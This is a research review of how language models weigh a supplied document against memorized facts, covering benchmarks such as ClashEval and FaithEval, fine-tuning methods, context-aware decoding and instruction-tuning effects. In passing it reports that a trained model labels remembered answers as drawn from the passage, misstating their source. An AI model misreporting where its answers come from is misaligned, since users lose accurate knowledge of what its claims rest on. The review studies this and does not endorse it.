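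A second test used SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and measured how often a model avoided copying its answer from the passage. One such question asks how British art has survived in Normandy, but the passage is about Norman art in Britain, which survives as stonework and metalwork. The untuned T5 answered with the stonework and metalwork. After training, it answered "In museums (irrelevant context)," which counts as a success whether or not it is right. On this test, the largest PaLM did six times as well after this training as after ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as well as the untuned model.

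Those two ratios imply that fine-tuning PaLM on ordinary question-answering data made it considerably worse at disregarding useless passages, since the untuned model avoided the decoys nearly four times as often. With altered passages, Li and colleagues' method was the only fine-tuning that consistently improved on the untuned models. But the untuned models also tended to ignore altered passages, and the larger ones did so more. This fits the common account that models rely on memorized facts over the supplied text, although the test included only facts that every model knew.

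Li and colleagues varied how carefully they matched passages to answers in training, without using altered passages, and then measured how often the models followed altered passages from TriviaQA. Their result may be the most useful one for anyone preparing training data. The figures are percentages.

| Training data, without altered passages | PaLM, 62 billion weights | Largest T5 |
|---|---|---|
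| Reference answer as the target, whatever the passage contains | 15 | 37 |
| Passage counts as relevant if it includes the answer's words | 20 | 51 |
| Stricter check that the passage supports the answer | 33 | 54 |
| The same, leaving out TriviaQA | 52 | 69 |

In all but the top row, when a passage failed the check, the model was trained to give its own remembered answer. The models followed the passage steadily more often as the mismatches became rarer. Longpre and colleagues had seen the same effect with poorly retrieved passages in much smaller models. The stricter check helped because a passage can contain the right words and still not answer the question. Li and colleagues attribute the last improvement to removing the mismatches that remained in TriviaQA, whose passages came from a search system. The test questions also came from TriviaQA, so the model may have improved partly because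 it never trained on that dataset and had less chance to memorize similar answers.

Training taught the models to answer from false passages, with little sign that they also learned the false facts. When asked without a passage, the largest PaLM gave the invented answer 0.6% of the time before training and 0.7% after. The biggest increase was in the smaller T5, from 6.1% to 7.2%.

### One answer from the passage and one from memory

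Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, avoided the choice between passage and memory by training a model to give both answers, with a label on each. When they differ, the user can see the conflict. Neeman and colleagues made up to four training examples from each question in Natural Questions. For "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?", they are:

| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
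|---|---|---|
| A list of Ukraine's seven neighbors | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The same list, with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None | unanswerable | Ukraine |
| An unrelated passage about an Indian epic | unanswerable | Ukraine |

Here the model is trained to abstain when the passage is empty or irrelevant, as in a closed-domain task, and to give its remembered answer separately. The target for the remembered answer is the dataset's reference answer, whether or not the model already knew it, so the training also taught the model some of the answers it was supposed to remember.

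Neeman and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on different combinations of these examples. They also trained versions that gave only the answer from the passage. The table shows the percentage of passage answers that were right.

| Training examples | Unaltered passages | Altered passages | Unrelated passages (should abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 79.3 | 66.8 | – |
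| Unaltered and altered | 80.7 | 79.6 | – |
| Unaltered, empty and unrelated | 80.8 | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| All four kinds | 78.3 | 85.0 | 99.3 |
| All four kinds, giving both answers | 78.1 | 84.9 | 99.5 |

The model abstained on only 27.7% of the unrelated passages in the test, which is surprising because it had trained on more than 85,000 such passages with "unanswerable" as the target. It abstained every time the passage was empty.

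When trained without altered passages, the version that gave one answer from the passage and one from memory abstained on 35.6% of the unrelated passages, though it should have abstained on all of them. In 64.3% of cases, almost all of the rest, its "passage" answer was identical to its answer from memory, so it was presenting what it remembered as coming from the passage.

Altered passages may have fixed this because they were the only training examples in which the remembered answer was wrong. In the other examples, the model had to learn when to answer, but it could answer from memory. Once some passages contradicted what it remembered, it had to find the answer in the passage, which also let it notice when the passage had none. Neeman and colleagues describe the two kinds of example as complementary, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

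These scores are probably too optimistic for real documents. The same program altered the passages for training and testing, as in the 2021 experiments. A passage about an Indian epic is also very easy to tell apart from one about European borders. The shoe shop's returns policy mentions refunds, so, like the decoys in SQuAD 2.0, it is a much more plausible place to find an answer about postage.

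The two answers were also not fully separate. On altered passages, they were the same 18.5% of the time even after training on all four kinds of example. One question asked for "the guy" on a reality show about the Kardashian family. When the passage named Jonathan Cheban, the model's answer from memory was Scott Disick. When the actor Jason Momoa's name replaced Cheban's, the answer from memory changed to Kanye West. Both Disick and West did appear on the show, but an answer that came from memory alone would not have changed with the passage. The model learned to write labels such as "from memory", and they may not describe where an answer came from.

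### Corrections written by GPT-4

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, to reduce invented content in both closed-domain and open-domain answers, partly with data from earlier models such as ChatGPT. For closed-domain tasks, it also had GPT-4 list the unsupported claims in one of its own responses, rewrite the response without them, and check the new version. OpenAI added pairs of original and corrected responses to the reward model's training data, with the corrected one marked as better.

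This method rewarded faithfulness more directly than InstructGPT's rankings did, because the two responses in a pair differed mainly in their unsupported claims, whereas a labeler's preference might depend on tone, length or other qualities. It also didn't need people to find the errors. But it could discourage only the unsupported claims that GPT-4 detected, and if GPT-4 misread a document when answering, it might well misread it again when checking. Removing unsupported claims also didn't necessarily teach the model to follow a document that contradicted what it had learned in training. Developers later used automated judgments of faithfulness directly as a reward.

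The *GPT-4 Technical Report* reports that GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations on OpenAI's internal evaluations, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. The larger gain was on closed-domain tasks, which supply a source text that a grader can check each claim against. These differences don't show how many errors remained. A rise from 50% to 79% would remove a little over half of the errors, while a rise from 70% to 99% would remove nearly all of them.

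GPT-4 also helped grade the closed-domain test as an automatic classifier, alongside human evaluators. It could have missed the same kinds of unsupported claims in both the corrections and the grading, leaving only the human evaluators to catch them.

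## What chat models do when the document contradicts them, 2023 to 2026

Chat models released since 2023 usually follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. They follow it less often when its claim is absurd, when they reliably produce the original fact without the document, or when the answer they learned also appears in the input. They do worse when the document contains no answer than when it contradicts them.

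Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the 2021 name swaps left passages too incoherent for a fair test, so they had a language model write complete false passages instead. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reproduce one of these passages, which gives Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. The passage also claims that the French government's website lists Néma as the capital and that the royal palace is there.

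Models often rejected the swapped names but nearly always followed the written passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models followed a written passage about 96% of the time when it was the only passage in the input. When the input also contained a passage supporting the remembered answer, models often gave that answer, much as the reader models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2022 used memory to choose between conflicting passages.

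Coherence may not be the whole explanation, because a written passage also repeats its claim and gives reasons for it. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that repeating a passage made models rely on it at least as much as adding an explanation did.

### Confidence and distance from the truth

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou measured how much it matters whether a false passage is slightly or wildly wrong. They had GPT-4o write nearly 1,300 questions from real pages on six subjects: drug dosages, Olympic records, news, and the dates, names and places in Wikipedia articles. They then changed the answer in each page by set amounts, multiplying dosages, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving dates by up to 100 years. For each name or place, they used a slight, a significant and a comical alteration, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn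 Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

Six chat models answered the questions with and without a document. The table covers cases where either the document or the model's remembered answer was right, but not both. The figures are percentages, and the remaining answers matched neither the document nor the remembered answer.

| | Document false: followed it | Document false: kept own answer | Document right: followed it | Document right: kept own answer |
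|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |

All six models followed correct documents much more often than false ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean they could detect errors in a document. The false documents in the table contradicted answers the models had right, and a model is probably more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

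Models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. For the three models whose token probabilities were available, Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer a model gave without a document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. The drop between a probability of 10% and one of 90% would be 8 to 36 points. The small models that Kim and colleagues trained on invented biographies had shown a similar pattern.

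Models also followed a document less often the further the document's answer was from the truth. When answers were altered by the same amount, Claude Opus adopted the false answer 30% less often than GPT-4o. The shoe shop's 21-day limit should be easy to follow, because it is close to the usual 30 days and a model has little reason to be confident about this shop. A limit of 21 minutes would be harder to follow.

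### Real documents and wrong memories

People often supply a document because the model's own information is missing or out of date. Kortukov and colleagues tested this more ordinary kind of conflict, in which the document is right and the model is wrong. They asked each model questions from six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, without the accompanying passages. They kept the questions where the model's answer was wrong and contradicted the passage, then asked them again with the unaltered passage.

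The models rarely kept their wrong answers when the document contradicted them. Across the six datasets, the rate was 0.4% to 3.4% for Llama 2 7B, 0.1% to 3.3% for Mistral 7B and 0.1% to 6.2% for the larger Mixtral. Wu and colleagues had found rates of 4% to 7% in comparable cases. Selection may partly explain both sets of results, since wrong answers are often guesses that the models change easily.

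Llama 2 misread the passage about thirteen times as often as it repeated its old answer. With the passage, it answered correctly 77.0% of the time on average, kept its old answer 1.6% of the time, and gave a new wrong answer 21.3% of the time. A system builder who wants better answers from true documents would therefore probably gain more from improving the model's reading than from suppressing its memory.

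A model could still keep a wrong answer from memory when that answer also appeared in the passage. One passage reports that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Asked for the main performer, the model answered "Beyoncé" both without the passage and with it. When Llama 2 kept a wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage 33% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% across all the conflicts.

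To test whether having the remembered answer in the prompt makes a model more likely to keep it, Kortukov and colleagues added that answer after the passage, following the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, the share of questions where Llama 2 kept its answer rose from 0.4% to 12.0%. Memory may not explain all of the increase, because another plausible name in the same place might also have misled the model sometimes. The result is still a reason for caution about multiple-choice tests, which put the remembered answer in the prompt whenever it is one of the options.

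### Passages with no answer, two answers or an absurd one

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested eighteen chat models on three kinds of difficult passage, including unanswerable and inconsistent ones. To make the unanswerable passages, a language model rewrote passages from ten existing datasets to remove the evidence for the answer. Each inconsistent passage joined an original to a copy that supported a different answer. The prompt told the models to use only the passage, and to reply "unknown" if it was unanswerable and "conflict" if it was inconsistent. These are the percentages of passages on which a selection of the models gave the correct one of these replies.

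| | No answer in the passage | Two conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 93.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9 | 56.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Phi-3 medium | 7.4 | 4.0 |

Even the best models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Some of the lowest scores partly reflect wording. Phi-3 medium's score rises from 7.4% to 25.3% if other ways of saying "unknown" count, while the scores for GPT-4o and Claude change by less than a point. Asking the models to explain their reasoning raised scores, with the best reaching 71.8%.

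The results for individual datasets suggest that many of the unsupported answers came from memory. GPT-4o abstained on 74.8% of the unanswerable questions from SQuAD, but on only 46.3% of those from TriviaQA and 18.0% of those from SearchQA, its two worst datasets. Both consist of trivia questions, which a chat model can often answer without a document. Kortukov and colleagues found that even Llama 2, a much weaker model, gave a wrong answer from memory that contradicted the passage for only about 30% of the questions in these two datasets, compared with 67% in SQuAD. If memory is the reason, models are least likely to abstain on questions they can answer without the document, and better recall could make this failure more common.

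The third kind of passage was counterfactual. Ming and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, picked a wrong option for each, and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. One passage claims that branches float because wood is magnetic, citing centuries of observation and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders.

With no passage, GPT-4o chose the scientifically correct option 96.3% of the time. When given a counterfactual passage and told to use only that passage, it chose the option the passage supported 47.5% of the time. People did so 95% of the time on a sample. GPT-4o's 47.5% is far below the 96% for the passages that Xie and colleagues had a model write, although both studies used fluent text. The questions probably account for much of the gap, because they cover basic science, which models know very well, and the options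 always included the answer the model remembered.

### Statements that only sound like answers

A document can also mention an answer without asserting it. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested how models handle this with 50 simple questions and one-sentence passages. They made three versions of each passage to distinguish reading from recall. One agreed with what the models knew, one contradicted it, and one was about invented people or things, such as the Zogloxians. A model could learn what the Zogloxians fought for only from the passage.

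When the passage made a plain statement, all the models scored close to 100% on the invented versions. On the contradicting versions, LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 with one of two prompts did about as well, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the other prompt scored below 70%. In 93% of the errors on these plain contradictions, the model wrongly replied that the passage did not contain the answer, and in the other 7% it answered from memory. Counting every failure to follow the passage as reliance on memory would therefore misdescribe most of these errors.

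Basmov and colleagues then changed the passages so that they no longer answered the question. A passage might say that the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights, that they might have, or that they would have done so in a more progressive society. In each case the model should have abstained. Most models handled "did not" well, unlike the reader models of 2022, which usually gave the negated answer anyway. But all of them did much worse with "might have" and with conditional sentences, where they tended to answer "women's rights" as if the passage had stated it as fact.

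One passage said that if Ryan Reynolds' romantic choices had been different, he would have been married to Scarlett Johansson in 2012. Asked whom he was married to that year, a model answered "Scarlett Johansson". On hypothetical sentences like this, models abstained least often when the answer in the passage matched what they had learned in training. Most abstained more often when the two conflicted, even though the hypothetical wording was the only good reason to abstain in either case. Contracts and medical notes are full of "may", "unless" and "if", so a test made of plain statements probably overstates how faithfully a model will answer from such documents.

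### Two remedies that need no training

The simplest remedy is to reword the question. *Context-Faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recasts it as a question about a narrator's opinion. Basmov and colleagues quote an example from this work, in which a passage names Elon Musk as chief executive of Twitter but the model answers "Jack Dorsey". The reworded prompt would attribute the passage to someone called Bob and ask who runs Twitter in Bob's opinion.

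The model could answer a question about Twitter from memory, but its training text contains nothing about this Bob, so the passage is the only evidence of what he thinks. The rewording also suits how base models learn, because in ordinary text an account of someone's opinion often repeats what that person has just said, even if it is false. Rashkin and colleagues similarly put "According to the source" in front of a claim when grading it.

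Attributing the passage to a speaker and asking for that speaker's opinion is easy and works with any model, but it only addresses the choice between the passage and memory. It doesn't help the model find the right sentence, and the passage may not contain an answer. When Basmov and colleagues compared prompts on 100 questions from SQuAD 2.0, asking for an opinion did not consistently beat a direct instruction to ignore outside knowledge. This was a weak test of the method because the questions were not chosen to conflict with what the models knew. On the hypothetical passages, direct instructions helped. For most models, asking afterwards whether the passage contained evidence for the answer helped further, but neither step removed the errors.

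The other remedy, context-aware decoding, changes how the model picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues describe it in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2024). A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice, with the document and without it, and combines the two scores:

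adjusted logit = (1 + *a*) × logit with the document − *a* × logit without it.

The same formula can be written as the logit with the document plus *a* times the change that the document caused. It therefore exaggerates the document's effect, and *a* sets by how much. Suppose that the document's answer and the remembered answer are single tokens with these logits, and *a* is 0.5:

| | With the document | Without it | Adjusted |
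|---|---|---|---|
| Document's answer | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 3.0 |
| Remembered answer | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

Ordinary decoding would favor the remembered answer. Adding the document raised the score of the document's answer by 2 and lowered the score of the remembered one by 0.5, and exaggerating these changes puts the document's answer first. If these were the only two possible tokens, the probability of the document's answer would rise from 38% to 68%. Any value of *a* above 0.2 would put it ahead.

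The method needs access to the logits and roughly twice the computation. It can also cause errors when the document and the model's memory agree. Suppose the model already knows the right answer, which has a logit of 4.0 with or without the document, while the document raises the logit of an irrelevant name from 0 to 3.0. With *a* at 0.5, the right answer stays at 4.0 but the irrelevant name rises to 4.5, so the model gives a wrong answer where it would have been right without the method.

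Context-aware decoding doesn't teach a model to abstain either. If the shop's policy doesn't mention postage, the logit for "The customer" may be about the same with and without the policy in the prompt, and the formula then barely changes that logit.

### Newer models

Later chat models appear to follow a plain contradiction even more readily. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, and sorted them into three equal groups by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the right type and put it into a bare sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", when the director was Gus Trikonis. The figures below show the percentage of questions on which each model gave the answer in the sentence, for the least and most viewed groups. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 questions, in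 which the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

| | Sentence alone: obscure / famous | After the model had given its own answer: obscure / famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 |
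| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 50.6 |

When given the sentence alone, four of the five models followed it almost every time, however famous the subject. Llama 4 was the exception, mostly on questions it could answer correctly without the sentence. When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, all five followed it 100% of the time.

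Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed up three situations. In the first, the document comes alone, and its quality matters most. In the second, the model has already committed to an answer, and the strength of its memory matters most. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to use, and that instruction matters more than document quality or memory strength. The experiment supports the second and third claims fairly well, but the prompt after the model's own answer also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so commitment was not the only thing that changed.

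The first claim is less well supported. The paper did not vary the quality of the documents, and the sentences it gave the models offered no evidence and were sometimes ridiculous. One named an Assyrian king from nearly 4,000 years ago as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. If four models follow sentences like these at least 94% of the time, a newer model may follow even an incoherent document.

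Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the near-perfect rates include many questions they could not answer from memory. But the high rates for famous subjects suggest that lack of knowledge is not the main reason for the near-perfect rates.

Results are less consistent with longer passages and harder tasks. Sun and colleagues started from questions on which real sources disagree, and asked each of six models in several ways to find which answer it favored. They then contradicted that answer with either a plausible passage, taken from a real source supporting the other answer, or an implausible one, which GPT-4o had rewritten to make it absurd. For example, a model that attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to boulders might read that they date from an alien dance party. The study used the same conflicts in several tasks.

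Models copied sentences about as well from passages that contradicted their prior knowledge as from those that didn't, but contradiction affected their performance when they had to explain and choose an answer, even when told to rely only on the passage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages consistent with its prior knowledge. The models had probably found the relevant sentence, since they could still copy it from such passages. The task asked for an explanation before the answer, which may have let the models reason their way to rejecting an absurd claim.

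When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one, which it often followed despite the instruction. Some of its changed answers may have been reasonable, because these questions have more than one defensible answer. GPT-5.5's 6.1% in the other study came from questions with a single right answer.

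These findings are hard to explain by a fixed preference for memory or for documents. In the 2026 experiment, changing the instruction reduced how often Claude followed the sentence from 100% to 7.6%. That is a larger effect than anyone has found by changing the passage, at least for simple facts and the three commercial models tested. A developer who wants answers from a document should say so in the prompt, though this will not prevent misreadings or invented answers to questions the document doesn't answer.

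### When following the document is right

*ClashEval* and *FaithEval* score the same behavior in opposite ways. In *ClashEval*, following a false document counted as an error. GPT-4o did so 61% of the time, and the study concluded that it deferred to documents too much. In *FaithEval*, following a counterfactual passage counted as a success. GPT-4o did so 47.5% of the time, and the study concluded that it deferred too little.

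The argument for following the document rests on why someone supplied it. Basmov and colleagues assume that a supplied text is more authoritative or more up to date than the model's memory. The person asking may also want to know what the document contains, whether or not it is true, as when a lawyer reads the other side's claims. A model that corrected apparent errors might tell the shoe shop's customer that the 21 days was a misprint.

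Wu and colleagues argue that models should not blindly repeat what they read. They cite Google's search summaries, which in 2024 recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found erroneous or satirical pages. A faithful summary of a joke doesn't help someone who wants to make a pizza, and repeating a drug dose that is wrong by a factor of ten could kill someone. Jeripity Venkata notes that models that readily follow documents are easy to correct, but also easy to mislead on purpose.

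Part of this disagreement is about how often documents are wrong, and the data from *ClashEval* allow a rough estimate of when resisting the document improves accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested a simple correction that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document and keeps the one that ranks higher. Because models are generally more confident with a document, the correction ranks each answer only against other answers given under the same condition, with or without a document. GPT-4o's accuracy, measured against the true answers, rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It followed false documents about a third as often as before, but rejected true documents in favor of a wrong memory about four times as often.

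That was a worthwhile trade-off because the benchmark gives equal weight to cases where the document is wrong and cases where the model is. With GPT-4o's figures, the correction reduces the total of these two kinds of error only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. For a firm's own contracts or a shop's own policy, that share is surely much lower. For pages from an open web search it could be higher, particularly if someone has planted false ones. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrong dose is much worse than a wrong returns period.

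A model can also report what the document says and add that this conflicts with what it learned in training: "The leaflet gives a maximum of 300 mg a day. That is ten times the usual figure, so check it with a pharmacist." This gives the reader the leaflet's contents and warns anyone about to take the drug. In 2022, Neeman and colleagues trained a model to do something similar by giving two answers, one from the passage and one from memory.

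This reply is unfaithful under the strict definition because the leaflet doesn't support its second sentence. But the reply doesn't attribute that sentence to the leaflet. A grader could instead check faithfulness only for claims that an answer attributes to the document, and judge other claims by whether they are true and clearly marked as outside knowledge.

How well models flag conflicts seems to depend on the prompt. GPT-4o flagged 93% of the inconsistent passages in *FaithEval* when told to write "conflict" if it found one. Sun and colleagues gave models two passages that disagreed, without telling them which source to prefer, and expected them to acknowledge and explain both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was not. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap between their results.

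Asking for warnings can also reduce accuracy when there is no conflict to report. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to ordinary passages that contained none, average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. The shoe shop has little to gain from warnings that its returns period is unusual, since its own policy settles the matter, but a hospital would probably accept many unnecessary warnings to catch one wrong dose.

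## How instruction tuning shifts the balance between document and memory, 2024 to 2026

Experiments since 2024 show that instruction tuning often makes a model follow a supplied document more closely at first, but that more training on the same data can undo much of the gain. The early gain is expected, because people who supply a document with a request usually want the model to use it. In one comparison of small models, the tuned versions followed a false statement given on its own much less often than their base models did.

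### A rise and then a fall

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models every 50 training steps during instruction tuning instead of only before and after it. They tuned three open base models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B) on three public collections of instructions and responses (Tulu, UltraChat and Alpaca). Each test measured how often the model gave the answer in its prompt when that answer contradicted something it had probably learned earlier.

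Most of the tests used documents. A program altered details in short biographies of 500 real people, and ChatGPT wrote passages about invented events, such as an earthquake in 2030 that forces Afghanistan to move its capital from Kabul to Herat. The answer appeared at different points in these passages because it had usually come near the start in those used by Xie and colleagues. Another test had no document, only an instruction that conflicted with a familiar saying, such as to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

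On the invented events, Llama 2 gave the passage's answer about 40% of the time before tuning on Tulu and almost 90% at its peak. On the sayings, the rate rose from 40% to 70%. Both rates then fell as training continued. In an overall comparison, Llama 2's reliance on the prompt rose from 30% to 60%, then dropped to around 35%. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion. It appeared across all three model families and all three datasets, and the peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the training data.

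Adding "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the prompt did not prevent the fall. Such an instruction may now work for the best models. Jeripity Venkata tested five in 2026, and all of them followed the document every time when told to use nothing else.

A developer could easily have missed the problem because the average score on four standard tests kept improving. One of them, SQuAD, tests reading, but its passages rarely contradict a model's memory, so a model that starts answering from memory instead of the passage can still give the right answer.

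Inversion means that a model loses part of what it gained during tuning, so it can still finish above its base model. Llama 2, for example, finished at 35%, slightly above its 30% before tuning. Kim and colleagues found that tuning Pythia on Tulu made it much more likely to accept a false capital, but Pythia may have accepted false capitals even more often partway through tuning.

### Why later training favors memory

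Goyal and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the decline in models' reliance on the document during instruction tuning. The first was that tuning taught the models facts that they then repeated in the tests. When the researchers removed the 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or capitals, Llama 2's tendency to follow a false capital in the document still rose and then fell. The second was that too few training examples came with a document. About 30% of Alpaca's examples include a separate input, and the decline persisted when the researchers trained only on those. It also persisted when they trained on SQuAD, where every answer is a phrase from the passage.

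Their explanation is that many training examples include a document the model doesn't need. Suppose one document says that Emmy loved playing the violin and another says that Einstein did. A model asked what instrument each person played needs the document to answer for Emmy, but it can answer for Einstein from memory. A model can also stop needing the document partway through a response. If a training example asks for the top scorers from a country named in the input, the model needs the input to name the first player. It can then guess the others from that player's name, because in training it always has the correct response so far.

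To find examples that needed their documents, Goyal and colleagues measured the perplexity of each response without the input. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a response whose tokens each have a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and a more predictable response scores lower. They then removed the 25% of Alpaca examples with the lowest perplexity. When they trained on the rest, reliance on the document barely fell from its peak, and with the same filter on SQuAD it did not fall at all. The smaller amount of training data probably doesn't explain this, since reliance still fell in training on the far smaller set of Alpaca examples that have an input.

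The order of the rise and fall comes from the way training responds to errors. For an answer of one token with probability *p*, the push that training gives to its logit is proportional to 1 − *p*, so unlikely answers have the most influence. Suppose 60 examples need the document and memory can answer another 40, with these invented probabilities:

| | Early in tuning | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer when the document is needed | 10% | 99% |
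| Combined push toward the document | 60 × 0.90 = 54 | 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 |
| Probability of the right answer when memory is enough | 80% | 95% |
| Combined push toward memory | 40 × 0.20 = 8 | 40 × 0.05 = 2 |

Early in instruction tuning, the push toward the document is nearly seven times as strong as the push toward memory. Later, the push toward memory is more than three times as strong as the push toward the document, but both are much weaker than before. This would explain why reliance on the document rises quickly and then falls slowly.

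Einstein's document also contains the right answer, so it isn't obvious why his example should favor memory at all. Goyal and colleagues show how it can with a very small model that has one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens, such as "Bangkok" (standing for the document), "Thailand" and "capital". The logit of a possible answer *a* is

logit(*a*) = *A*<sub>doc</sub> · *v*<sub>doc</sub>(*a*) + *A*<sub>subject</sub> · *v*<sub>subject</sub>(*a*) + *A*<sub>relation</sub> · *v*<sub>relation</sub>(*a*),

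where each *A* is the share of attention on a token and each *v* is how strongly that token favors the answer. Suppose that before tuning, "Thailand" favors "Bangkok" with a strength of 4, and the document favors its own answer with a strength of only 2. Moving a tenth of the attention from the document to "Thailand" then raises the logit of "Bangkok" by 0.2, so training makes that move, although the document was right. If a later document names Chiang Mai as the capital, the same move lowers the logit of "Chiang Mai" by 0.2 and raises that of "Bangkok" by 0.4.

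Goyal and colleagues prove that with a suitable learning rate, attention in this small model moves toward the document in the first training step and back toward the subject in the next. Training examples with no document increase the model's reliance on memory. Training can also store new facts in the weights. Once a model has memorized that Emmy plays the violin, it can answer her example without the document too.

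The filtering experiment is more convincing than the proof, which covers only two steps of a one-layer model and is weak evidence about a model with 7 billion weights. In Llama 2, attention to the document did rise and then fall during tuning on Alpaca, though Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in the model's answers. The explanation also fits what happens in pretraining, where a model comes to favor whichever source predicts the text better.

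None of the remedies they tried worked in every case. Filtering out the predictable examples lowered scores on the standard tests, and it is impractical for the many datasets that don't separate the document from the request. They also added passages with swapped answers, as Longpre and colleagues had done in 2021. On Alpaca, where the new examples came to 10% of the original data, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better on the sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD dropped from 76% to 62%. On Tulu, where the new examples came to only 1%, they helped little and did not significantly change accuracy on SQuAD.

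Goyal and colleagues attribute the drop in SQuAD accuracy to training that discouraged factually correct answers. That can't be the whole reason, because a model that had learned to copy from its passage would still have answered SQuAD questions correctly.

Their last remedy was to update only the weights that determine attention, leaving unchanged those more likely to store facts. This helped on the invented events but not on the biographies or sayings, and it could lower standard scores.

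### Chat formats and training without documents

A tuned model normally receives its input in a chat template, a format with special markers that show where the user's text ends and the model's reply begins. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that these markers can make a model worse at retrieving information from the user's text. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park inside a long, unrelated text, asked the model about it, and scored the reply by the share of the sentence's key words it contained.

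In a comparison of eight open models with their tuned versions, most of the tuned models retrieved less than their base models when prompted with the chat template, and much of the loss disappeared without it. In the worst case, the base model scored 100%, while the tuned model scored 99% without the template and 85% with it. Tuning therefore left the ability to find the target sentence largely intact, but the chat template interfered with it.

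Wang and colleagues examined an attention head that normally attends strongly to the user's text. With the template, some of its attention shifted from the user's text to the model's own reply in every model they tested. To test whether this shift mattered, they reduced the attention that such heads gave to everything except the user's text. This raised Llama 2 13B's score from 92.1% to 93.8%, while removing the template raised it to 95.8%. Reducing that attention also slightly lowered the model's score on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic.

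Like Goyal and colleagues, they blame training responses that depend little on the input, but they identify these responses by attention instead of perplexity. An example counts as dependent on the user's text if an attention head in one of the middle layers gives that text more than 60% of its attention, on average, while the model generates the response. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, met this standard, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM, another public dataset.

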